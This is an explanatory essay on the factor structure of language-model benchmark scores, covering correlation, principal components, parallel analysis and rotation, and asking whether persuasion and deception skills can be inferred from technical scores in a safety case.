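# The factor structure of language model benchmark scores and where social skills fit

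## The question and the statistics it rests on

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, so that models' scores can be compared. Popular benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming and commonsense puzzles. Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the others, so researchers can describe dozens of scores with one or a few statistical dimensions. The factor structure of a set of tests is the number of dimensions it needs and how strongly each test is linked to each dimension.

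A benchmark score is sometimes poor evidence of an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists some of the reasons: a model may have been trained on the questions, the answer key may contain errors, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the result. Combining many imperfect tests into a few dimensions is partly an attempt to overcome these flaws.

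Popular benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Social skills include at least social reasoning (understanding what people think, feel and intend), persuasion (changing minds or behaviour) and deception (creating false beliefs). Whether these skills follow the same main dimension as the technical ones is an open question, and some safety decisions depend on the answer.

### A release decision

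Suppose a developer has a new model ready for release. The model has failed tests of hacking and of autonomous work, in which it must complete a long task without help. Nobody has yet tested whether it can manipulate people, which would take time and human volunteers. A colleague argues that this test is unnecessary, because a model this weak at technical tasks can hardly be a skilled manipulator. Should the developer accept that argument?

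The argument would have to go into a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation, railways and other industries use them too. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the colleague needs evidence as well as a plausible idea.

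The simplest safety argument a developer can make is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, put it as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and Buhl and colleagues add that this must hold even if the system attempts the harm. An inability argument is therefore about what a model can do when it tries. Whether it tries, asked or unasked, is a question of willingness, which belongs to what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call a trustworthiness argument, in which the model could do the harm but reliably does not. The distinction matters for social skills because a model that declines to write a manipulative message gets a low score on a persuasion test, however well it could have written one.

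Clymer and colleagues set out how an inability argument runs:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies either.
3. The developer trains the model further on the proxy tasks, for instance with demonstrations by people, and it still fails.
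4. The developer argues that this extra training would have brought the skill out if it were there, that the model will not acquire the skill while in service, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

Clymer and colleagues expect trouble with the claim about the red team, since no team thinks of everything.

In the hacking example from Goemans and colleagues, the attacker might be a non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, and the claim is that the model does no better on them than a novice professional, whom they call a cybersecurity apprentice. They call the inference from the exercises to real attacks "substitution" because it replaces a claim about one object with a claim about a similar one, and they require the exercises to be representative of real attacks.

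They also keep cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control in separate cases, and their template doesn't use a model's failure at hacking to rule out other kinds of harm. The colleague's argument does, because it substitutes hacking tests for manipulation tests. That works only if the two skills are correlated across models so closely that a low hacking score practically guarantees a low manipulation score.

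### Correlation

The correlation between two tests, usually written *r*, measures how closely their scores go together across a group of models. To calculate it, we first standardise the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average. Each standardised score is the number of standard deviations a model is above or below the average. The correlation is the average, over all models, of the product of the two standardised scores. It runs from -1 to 1. It is high when models that do well on one test do about equally well on the other, and near zero when one score is no guide to the other. Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks instead of their scores.

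Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the two tests have in common, where variance is the spread of scores between models (the standard deviation squared). Even a correlation of 0.7, which sounds strong, means the tests share only about half their variance, and a correlation of 0.4 means they share 16%.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), computed such correlations for boys at an English preparatory school. He used their standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and measured how finely each boy could tell two musical tones apart. All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.40 between music and tone discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French. Classics had the highest correlations with nearly everything, French came next, and the values fell almost without exception toward the two musical measures. Spearman concluded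 that all the subjects drew on one common function, each to a different degree.

To measure those degrees, he corrected the correlations for measurement error. Classics then correlated 0.99 with the common function, mathematics 0.86, music 0.70, and the ability to judge small differences in weight, which he had tested in a village school, only 0.44. The correction is rough (elsewhere in the paper it produces impossible correlations of 1.01 and 1.04), and his chief result came from 22 pupils. But later research has also found that ability tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives an average correlation between human ability tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, and reports the pattern in many cultures and several other species.

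Spearman was careful about what he inferred about individuals from a correlation. The best musician in the school was nowhere near the top in his studies, and Spearman saw no contradiction, because a correlation measures only the strength of a tendency. Likewise, a developer releasing a particular model can't be sure how it will do on one benchmark from its score on another, even if the two are correlated across models.

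### One factor, four tests

Spearman's idea has a simple modern form. The one-factor model holds that each standardised score is the sum of two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is not observed directly, and each model has one value of it. The loading, which ranges from -1 to 1, measures how strongly a test is linked to the factor. The remainder is everything else, which teaching slides from UCLA (2020) divide into error and what is specific to the test. A factor is called the general factor when every test in a battery is linked to it and it accounts for most of the variance the tests share.

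The one-factor model makes the strong assumption that the remainders of different tests are uncorrelated. If we multiply the scores of two tests and average over language models, every term that contains a remainder averages to zero, so the correlation between the two tests equals the product of their loadings.

The developer now has four tests. Hacking loads 0.9 on the factor, autonomous work 0.8, social reasoning 0.7 and persuasion 0.4. These loadings are invented, and everything else follows from them.

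| | Hacking | Autonomous work | Social reasoning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Loading squared | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with hacking | | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with autonomous work | | | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Correlation with social reasoning | | | | 0.28 |

Hacking and autonomous work correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, hacking and persuasion at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the two social tests at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, the lowest of the six correlations. All six are positive, and they shrink from left to right as Spearman's did. Their average is 0.48, about what psychologists find in people.

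The squared loadings add up to 2.10. Each of the four standardised tests has a variance of 1, so the factor explains 2.10 / 4 = 52.5% of the total variance. A paper could truthfully report that one general factor accounts for more than half of the differences between models and that every test loads positively on it. This could easily seem to support the colleague's argument.

But 52.5% is an average, and the share of variance the factor explains ranges from 16% to 81% across tests. It explains only 16% of the variance in persuasion, and the other 84% comes from things the technical tests do not measure. If scores are normally distributed, a model two standard deviations below average on both technical tests has about a 3% chance of being above average at social reasoning and about a 20% chance of being above average at persuasion. These averages cover only the models in the sample, and all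 or none of those models may be persuasive enough to cause harm.

### Components and factors

Many studies of benchmark scores compute principal components instead of fitting the one-factor model, which affects the numbers they report. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first component uses the weights that capture as much of the total variance as possible. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many components as tests. The variance a component captures is its eigenvalue. With standardised tests, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so in a battery of four, a component with an eigenvalue of 2 captures half the variance.

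Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, describes principal component analysis as purely algebraic. Principal components can be computed for any table of scores without assuming anything about what produced the scores. A factor model, by contrast, assumes that something unobserved produces the shared part of the scores and that the remainders are unrelated. Principal component analysis has no remainders because, according to the UCLA slides, it treats all variance as common variance.

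On the four tests above, the first component has an eigenvalue of 2.48 and captures 62% of the variance, while the factor explained 52.5% of the variance in the same scores. Persuasion has a loading of 0.55 on the component (a component loading is the correlation between the test and the component) and 0.40 on the factor, so its shared variance appears to be 31% instead of 16%. The component loading is higher because the component is a sum that includes the persuasion score, so persuasion is partly being correlated with itself. This inflation shrinks as the number of tests grows, but it is large enough to matter in batteries of five or six benchmarks, which are common.

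Neither method can establish that a single ability exists inside the models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical regularity, which anyone can compute from the table of correlations, from a causal capacity that would explain it. Psychologists have argued over this since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that tests drawing on overlapping sets of many small abilities will correlate positively even without a single general ability. Krakauer adds that language models call for extra caution because developers build each model to improve on the one before, whereas psychologists sample people from a natural population. Later models therefore tend to score higher than early ones on all the benchmarks, which by itself pushes the correlations up.

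### How many factors

Every table has as many components as tests, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, because a component should capture more variance than a single test does. In small samples, the rule keeps too many components. The eigenvalues always average 1, so unless they are all equal, the largest must exceed 1 even if the scores are pure noise.

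The psychologist John Horn proposed a better comparison, called parallel analysis, in 1965. Researchers shuffle each test's scores among the models, independently of the other tests. This preserves each test's distribution of scores but breaks any connection between tests. They compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, repeat the procedure many times, and keep only the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the typical shuffled eigenvalue of the same rank. Parallel analysis is among the more accurate rules available, but it can miss something important, as the four-test example will show.

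### When the social tests share something else

Suppose the correlation between social reasoning and persuasion were 0.60 instead of 0.28, and every other number in the table stayed the same.

One factor can no longer reproduce the correlations in the table. Hacking, autonomous work and social reasoning still fit loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Persuasion then needs a loading of 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 to match its correlation with hacking, and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 to match autonomous work, but 0.60 / 0.7 = 0.86 to match social reasoning. No single loading matches all three, and any compromise gets several correlations wrong.

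A second factor that loads zero on the technical tests and 0.57 on each social test fixes this. The correlation between the social tests is now the sum of the two factors' contributions, 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.60, and the other five correlations stay the same. Together the two factors explain 68.5% of the variance. In this imaginary example, models differ socially in ways their general level doesn't explain, and no technical test can detect those differences.

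Partial correlation is the tool for finding such leftovers. It is the correlation that remains between two tests, *x* and *y*, after the removal of a third variable, *z*, from both:

partial *r* = (*r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz) / √((1 − *r*xz²)(1 − *r*yz²))

The two social tests in the original table have a partial correlation of zero after controlling for the general factor, since 0.28 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0. In the altered table, the partial correlation is 0.32 / 0.65, or about 0.49. Controlling for a variable can also raise a correlation. When Spearman reanalyzed another researcher's data, the correlation between tone discrimination and mental ability rose from 0.24 to about 0.35 after he controlled for the children's ages. With language models, the obvious variable to control for is general capability, but researchers can't observe the general factor directly, so they have to use an estimate such as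 a model's average score. If the estimate is poor, some of the general factor's effect remains and can look like a separate social skill.

The two factors can be described in more than one way. The UCLA slides show that rotating factors, which means turning the axes along which one reads the loadings, changes how the variance is distributed among them but not the total. The altered table therefore fits both a general factor plus an additional social factor and a technical factor plus a social factor that correlates with it at about 0.7, with no mathematical basis for choosing between them. Two papers could report the same correlations and still reach different conclusions about whether a general factor exists.

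The rules for counting factors also fail on the altered table. The data now need two factors instead of one, but the first component explains 65% of the variance, up from 62%, and the second eigenvalue is still about 0.8. Shuffled scores on four tests give a second eigenvalue of 1 or slightly more, so parallel analysis on the components keeps only the first, as does the Kaiser criterion.

Two social tests are too few to reveal a separate social dimension. Adding a twin of each test, with the same loadings, makes a battery of eight and raises the second eigenvalue to about 1.2. That is large enough to distinguish from shuffled data with hundreds of models, but probably not with a few dozen. A study that includes one or two social benchmarks among many technical ones is therefore likely to find a single dominant dimension whether or not social skills form a separate one.

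## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Since 2023, several research groups have run factor or component analyses on language models' benchmark scores. They report anywhere from one to eight factors, and the largest factor explains a third of the variance in one analysis and 85% in another. These results differ mostly because the researchers chose different models, tests and methods. The underlying pattern is the positive manifold that psychologists also find in people, in which scores on different tests correlate positively. Hardly any of these analyses include a test of a social skill.

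### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used scores from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. They kept 27 tasks and 29 models. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs, and rotated the factors in a way that allows them to correlate.

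Comprehension, which covers tasks such as answering questions about a passage, explained 33% of the variance. Language modelling, which means predicting the next word in various kinds of text, explained 31%, and reasoning explained 17%. Together the three factors explained about 82%.

The fit was poor, though. The usual measure of fit, the RMSEA, grows with the gap between the correlations a factor model implies and the correlations in the data. Researchers generally look for 0.08 or less, and here it was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with few language models. This method sorted most of the tasks into the same three groups.

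The same scores can support both three factors and a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and language modelling correlated 0.22 with reasoning. If a general factor produced these correlations, each would be the product of two factors' loadings on it. Solving the three equations gives loadings of 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, so the general factor would be almost the same as comprehension. These figures are very rough because there were only 29 models. The confidence interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from -0.14 to 0.53.

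Ilić (2023) argued for a single factor in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*. He used scores from all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The tests were 57 subject exams from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, plus ARC Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a story) and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions). Many exams were too hard for the models of the time, so Ilić kept a test only if at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more on it, just above the 25% expected from guessing. This left about 20 of the MMLU exams and all three other tests.

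The remaining tests had an average correlation of 0.84, and one factor explained 85% of the variance. Ilić also found that one factor explained 85% of the variance in a separate set of 88 models and ten language-understanding tests. He then split the leaderboard tests at random into two sets of ten, extracted a general factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two factors correlated 0.99 on average.

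Three of Ilić's four rules for choosing the number of factors supported one factor, and parallel analysis supported two. Ilić rejected the second factor because it correlated 0.8 with the first and was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA. When he kept a single factor, TruthfulQA had a loading of 0.57, by far the lowest, so the factor explained 32% of its variance. Most of the other tests had loadings above 0.9.

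Part of this gap may be noise, because random error makes up more of the variation in scores when models differ little on a test. TruthfulQA scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for the marketing exam, which had a loading of 0.98. The two tests with the next lowest loadings, college mathematics (0.74) and global facts (0.78), also had small spreads. But college mathematics had an even smaller spread than TruthfulQA and a higher loading, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

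Ilić and Gignac returned to the leaderboard in March 2024 with a more carefully selected sample. Many entries were near-copies of one another, so they removed redundant models, which left 591 of 3,862. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Two less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results.

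Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor above four narrower ones, following theories of human intelligence, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model also fitted badly, although parallel analysis had indicated one factor. A bifactor model did fit. In it, every test loaded on the general factor, and some tests also loaded on a narrower factor for knowledge and reading that was uncorrelated with the general one. Ilić and Gignac also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, including two history exams that correlated 0.97. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and its loadings averaged 0.81.

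In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. One likely reason this share is lower than in language models is that people get tired and distracted, which makes their scores noisier. Half of the 12 tests given to the models had a reliability (the share of variance that is not random error) of 0.97 or more, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. With human levels of noise, an average correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.58, which is still above the 0.45 to 0.50 found in people. Ilić and Gignac add that their tests were more alike than those in a full human test battery, and that this may have inflated the general factor.

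### Larger samples and more factors

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten newer and harder benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading at 0.943, followed by two programming benchmarks at 0.926 and 0.922. Even the lowest loading was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. If the one-factor model holds, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam correlate at about 0.943 × 0.768 = 0.72.

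In all the analyses so far, the researchers derived the factors from the data, either because the analysis was exploratory or because a planned structure had failed. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers write down several possible structures in advance and compare how well each fits. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the models' right and wrong answers to individual questions instead of total scores. Fitting thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computing, so they drew repeated samples of questions from each of six benchmarks and averaged the results.

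They compared six structures:

| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, none correlated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single factor explains everything shared | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor acts through one factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
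| Bifactor | A general factor plus an uncorrelated factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The AUC is the chance that the fitted structure gives a higher score to a right answer than to a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hardy and colleagues calculated it on answers they had left out of the fitting, to catch structures that fit the data only because they are flexible. The correlated bifactor structure had the best RMSEA but the second-worst AUC, a sign of overfitting. They chose the plain bifactor structure, though the hierarchical one did almost as well.

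Whichever structure Hardy and colleagues tried, some pairs of questions stayed correlated in ways that none of the factors explained, which violates the assumption that the unexplained parts of the scores are uncorrelated. About 9% of the variance in scores was linked to who had submitted the model, which is more than was linked to the model's architecture or type. They also warn that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models, so a sample of 4,000 provides much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

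The analysis with the most factors is by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks themselves, wording each task in three ways and averaging the scores. The models, all trained to follow instructions, came from 24 families and included open and commercial ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the free-form answers.

The researchers found eight factors, which they call skills: general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. They used language models to generate names from the tasks with the highest loadings on each factor, then edited the names. Removing a random 30% of the models shifted the factors by less than 14 degrees on average, and removing any single task shifted them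 by at most 2.4 degrees.

Their method for choosing eight factors is weaker. They used the Kaiser criterion and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, random scores would produce well over a dozen components that pass the Kaiser criterion, so passing it is weak evidence that a factor is real.

Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Across the 13 models that appeared in both, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. A plain average of all the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. The factors may still be useful for describing where a model is strong or weak.

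### The component that separates Claude

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. That number predicts scores on individual benchmarks well, which it would not do if the benchmarks had little in common.

Epoch AI then ran a principal component analysis on the benchmarks created since 2023, and the first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and similar in size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. These weights are smaller than loadings would be because their squares add up to 1. With 18 benchmarks, equal weights would be 0.24 each.

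The second component was just large enough to stand out from shuffled data. It gives positive weights to benchmarks on which a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps: office work in a simulated company (0.42), computer use (0.37 and 0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It gives negative weights to video understanding (-0.35), a visual physics test (-0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (-0.26).

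The post first described this component as a tendency for models to be good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague of the author said, "it's Claude." The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all made by OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

"Claudiness" therefore probably reflects the developers' priorities. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that developers have to work on some abilities separately. If that is also true of social skills, a developer that trained its models specifically for conversation or sales could create a separate dimension. An analysis could detect it only if the benchmarks included tests of those skills.

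### Why the numbers differ

Correlations between benchmark scores depend on how different the models are. Ilić's sample ran from models with 1 million parameters to models with 180 billion, and this wide range pushes up all the correlations because very small models are bad at everything. The correlations fall when researchers compare only models of similar ability, an effect called range restriction. For example, suppose two tests correlate 0.84, Ilić's average. If we keep only models from a band in which scores on the first test vary half as much, the correlation drops to about 0.61. A developer comparing its new model with a few close rivals has a similarly narrow range, so the published figures overstate how well one test would predict another for those models. Krakauer has also found that the general factor's share changes over time.

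The choice of tests matters just as much. Most of Ilić's tests were subject exams from a single benchmark, all in the same multiple-choice format, so their scores should be expected to correlate. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests were bundles of knowledge questions that correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. The average correlation was 0.73 across all their tests, but 0.63 across the six shortest, which left out those bundles. Epoch AI mixed science questions with computer use, video and games, which is probably one reason its first component explains only about half of the variance.

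Missing scores are another source of difference. Ilić was missing 0.02% of his data and filled the gaps with averages, which hardly affects the results. Epoch AI had far more gaps because few models have scores on every benchmark. It kept any model with at least eight scores, and its published weights cover 18 benchmarks, so for some models it had to estimate more than half of the scores. It filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models. Such estimates agree with the model's other scores by construction, which tends to strengthen the shared component. Epoch AI's figure of "about half" might therefore be too high, but nobody can tell by how much without the missing scores.

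Rotation explains much of the difference between finding one factor and finding eight. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and favors solutions in which each test loads highly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Ilić points out that such rotations make it mathematically impossible to find a general factor, because they divide it among the other factors.

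The altered four-test example from the previous section shows how. Before rotation, a general factor explained 52.5% of the variance and an additional social factor 16%. After a varimax rotation of the same loadings, a technical factor explains about 38% and a social factor about 30%:

| | General factor | Social factor | Rotated technical factor | Rotated social factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
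| Autonomous work | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Social reasoning | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Persuasion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Every test still loads positively on both rotated factors, but someone who saw only the two right-hand columns could easily conclude that there are two separate skills of about equal importance. So Maimon and colleagues' eight factors do not contradict the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found, because a general factor could underlie all eight and varimax would hide it.

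### Where the social tests are

None of these analyses was designed to measure persuasion, deception or social reasoning. The closest tests in them are listed below. If a study has several factors, the loading is for the factor named.

| Analysis | Closest test | What the model has to do | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | BBQ | Answer questions about members of social groups without relying on stereotypes | 1.01 (reasoning) |
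| Burnell and colleagues | CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | 0.83 (reasoning) |
| Ilić | Marketing exam | Answer multiple-choice questions about marketing | 0.98 (general factor) |
| Ilić | Business ethics exam | Answer multiple-choice questions about business ethics | 0.95 (general factor) |
| Maimon and colleagues | DailyDialog | Label the emotion or purpose of a line in an everyday conversation | 0.78 (general language understanding) |
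| Maimon and colleagues | BBQ | As above | 0.73 (entailment and bias) |
| Maimon and colleagues | CivilComments | As above | 0.38 (social and ethical judgment) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | τ-Bench | Help a simulated user by talking to them and taking actions | 0.818 (general factor) |
| Epoch AI | SimpleBench | Answer trick questions about everyday life, some involving social situations | Weight of 0.27 (first component) |

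(A loading can exceed 1 when factors are allowed to correlate, because it is then a weight and no longer a correlation. It is often a sign that the solution is unstable.)

Ilić and Gignac's closest equivalent to a measure of social skills is a bundle of exam questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy, which correlated 0.98 with a bundle of health questions. Hardy and colleagues did not test for a social factor. In each of their six structures, every factor is either general or specific to a single benchmark, so a social ability that showed up in a few questions from several benchmarks would have been left among the unexplained correlations.

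Most of the tests in the table are poor measures of the skills that worry the developer, so the loadings, though mostly high, support the colleague's view less than they first appear to. A model can pass a marketing exam by remembering what a textbook says about advertising, without being able to sell anything. Recognising toxic comments and labelling emotions are text classification tasks. They involve a simple part of social reasoning, and neither requires the model to change what someone believes.

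No test in these analyses, including TruthfulQA, measures whether a model can deceive someone. A model that repeats a popular misconception on TruthfulQA may simply have learned the misconception.

τ-Bench is the most interesting entry because the model has to deal with another party over a conversation. The general factor explains 67% of the variance in τ-Bench scores, about the same as for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the simulated user comes with a problem and wants help. Handling that request takes patience and careful bookkeeping, and very little persuasion.

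Maimon and colleagues' "social and ethical judgment" is the only factor with a social name, and the evidence for it is weak. Its highest loadings are 0.38 for CivilComments and 0.33 for MMLU, so it explains 14% of the variance in CivilComments scores and 11% in MMLU scores. GPT-4o-mini scores highest on this factor, followed by two BLOOMZ models with 3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Maimon and colleagues suggest that these models had more training against toxic text. That may well be right, but such a small model ranking third is a good reason to doubt that the factor measures social judgment in general.

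The same tests also load on different factors in different studies. CivilComments, a toxicity detection test, loaded at 0.83 on the same factor as school mathematics in Burnell and colleagues' 2023 analysis, and at 0.38 on a separate factor in an analysis two years later. We can't learn much about toxicity detection in general from either loading, because each depends on the models, the other tests and the rotation.

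### What a missing test could have shown

There are no loadings for persuasion and deception, and they can't be inferred from the loadings of other tests, because a factor analysis estimates loadings from the correlations between the tests it includes. If the developer in the original four-test example had never run the persuasion test, the correlations between hacking, autonomous work and social reasoning would still be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analysis would still return loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for those three tests, whether persuasion's true loading was 0.9, 0.4 or below zero.

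Even a very strong general factor doesn't show that the same structure would hold for other kinds of tests. If the factor explains 85% of the variance in 23 exams, that result applies only to those exams. Stability checks have the same limit. Maimon and colleagues showed that dropping a task hardly changes their factors, and Ilić showed that two random halves of his tests yield nearly the same general factor. Both checks use only tests already in the set, so neither can predict what would happen if someone added a different kind of test.

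Haznitrama and colleagues provide a real example of such an addition. They gave ten models three kinds of puzzles adapted from neuropsychological tests of specific mental functions. In one kind, Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists regard it as a standard measure of abstract reasoning in people. The models' average over all the puzzles correlated 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only 0.09 with that benchmark average.

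Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation may be low because several of them were bad at reading images. Still, one factor explained 75% of the variance in the ten standard benchmarks, which would suggest a much higher correlation. The example also shows that an average can correlate strongly with the general factor even when one of its parts does not. A combined "social skills" score could therefore correlate strongly with the general factor even if a persuasion test within it did not. The same could be true of the total score on a large mixed benchmark and the questions in it that researchers rated as socially demanding.

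### Whether labels can be trusted

One way around the missing tests would be to rely on benchmark labels. If benchmarks labelled "reasoning" always behaved alike, and benchmarks labelled "persuasion" did too, one good persuasion test would be enough to show where persuasion fits. Psychologists check such labels by looking for convergent validity, which means that scores on tests of the same thing correlate, and discriminant validity, which means that scores on tests of different things correlate less.

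Technical benchmarks correlate strongly even across categories, so their category labels add only a little information. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (62% shared variance) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (46%).

Desai and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found even less of a difference among capability benchmarks, where those with different labels agreed about as much as those with the same label. This weak discriminant validity is what we would expect if the general factor produced most of the agreement. Safety benchmarks had weak convergent validity. Those with the same label often agreed only weakly, so two tests labeled as measuring the same safety property may rank the same models quite differently.

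Tests of persuasion and deception often serve as safety tests, so they may have this problem too. Suppose two persuasion tests correlated only 0.3 and had nothing in common except the general factor. The product of their loadings on that factor would then be 0.3, so the loadings could be about 0.55 each, or 0.9 and 0.33. In the second case, persuasion would appear to follow the general factor closely in a study that included only the first test, but only weakly in a study that included only the second.

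## Scaling studies and why scores rise together

A factor analysis can only give loadings for tests that models have taken. Scaling studies seem to offer a way around this, because they predict strong models' scores on one test from their scores on others. They also bear on why benchmark scores rise together. Persuasion should rise with the other skills if one ability inside the models links them all. But if scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once, persuasion will rise with the rest only as long as developers treat it like the other skills.

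### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the computation used to train it (its compute). Developers usually find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which few other researchers can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used existing public models instead.

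They began with the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, science, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All 77 were base models, which have not gone through post-training.

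Next, they reduced the eight scores to three principal components. A model's score on any benchmark is then approximately a weighted sum of its values on the components, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃:

benchmark score ≈ γ₁*S*₁ + γ₂*S*₂ + γ₃*S*₃

Each benchmark has its own weights γ. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and captured nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third emphasised programming. The three components together captured about 97%.

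The third step relates the components to compute, *C*, within each family:

*S* ≈ θ × log(*C*) + ν

θ and ν differ between families because some training recipes turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues estimated *C* as 6 × parameters × tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations for the smallest Llama 2. Within families, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with log(*C*), and the line explained over 90% of the variation. But 18 of the 21 families have five models or fewer, and a line easily fits so few points.

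Scores on one benchmark can also fall as scores on others rise. In the Pythia family, scores on the commonsense test HellaSwag rose from 27% to 70% as the models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while TruthfulQA scores fell from 48% to 33%. Larger models of that generation had probably learned popular misconceptions better.

The last step predicts a new task. If *p* is a model's accuracy on it, then

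log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0% and 100%. The researchers usually estimated β and α from the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested the formula on the 30 larger ones.

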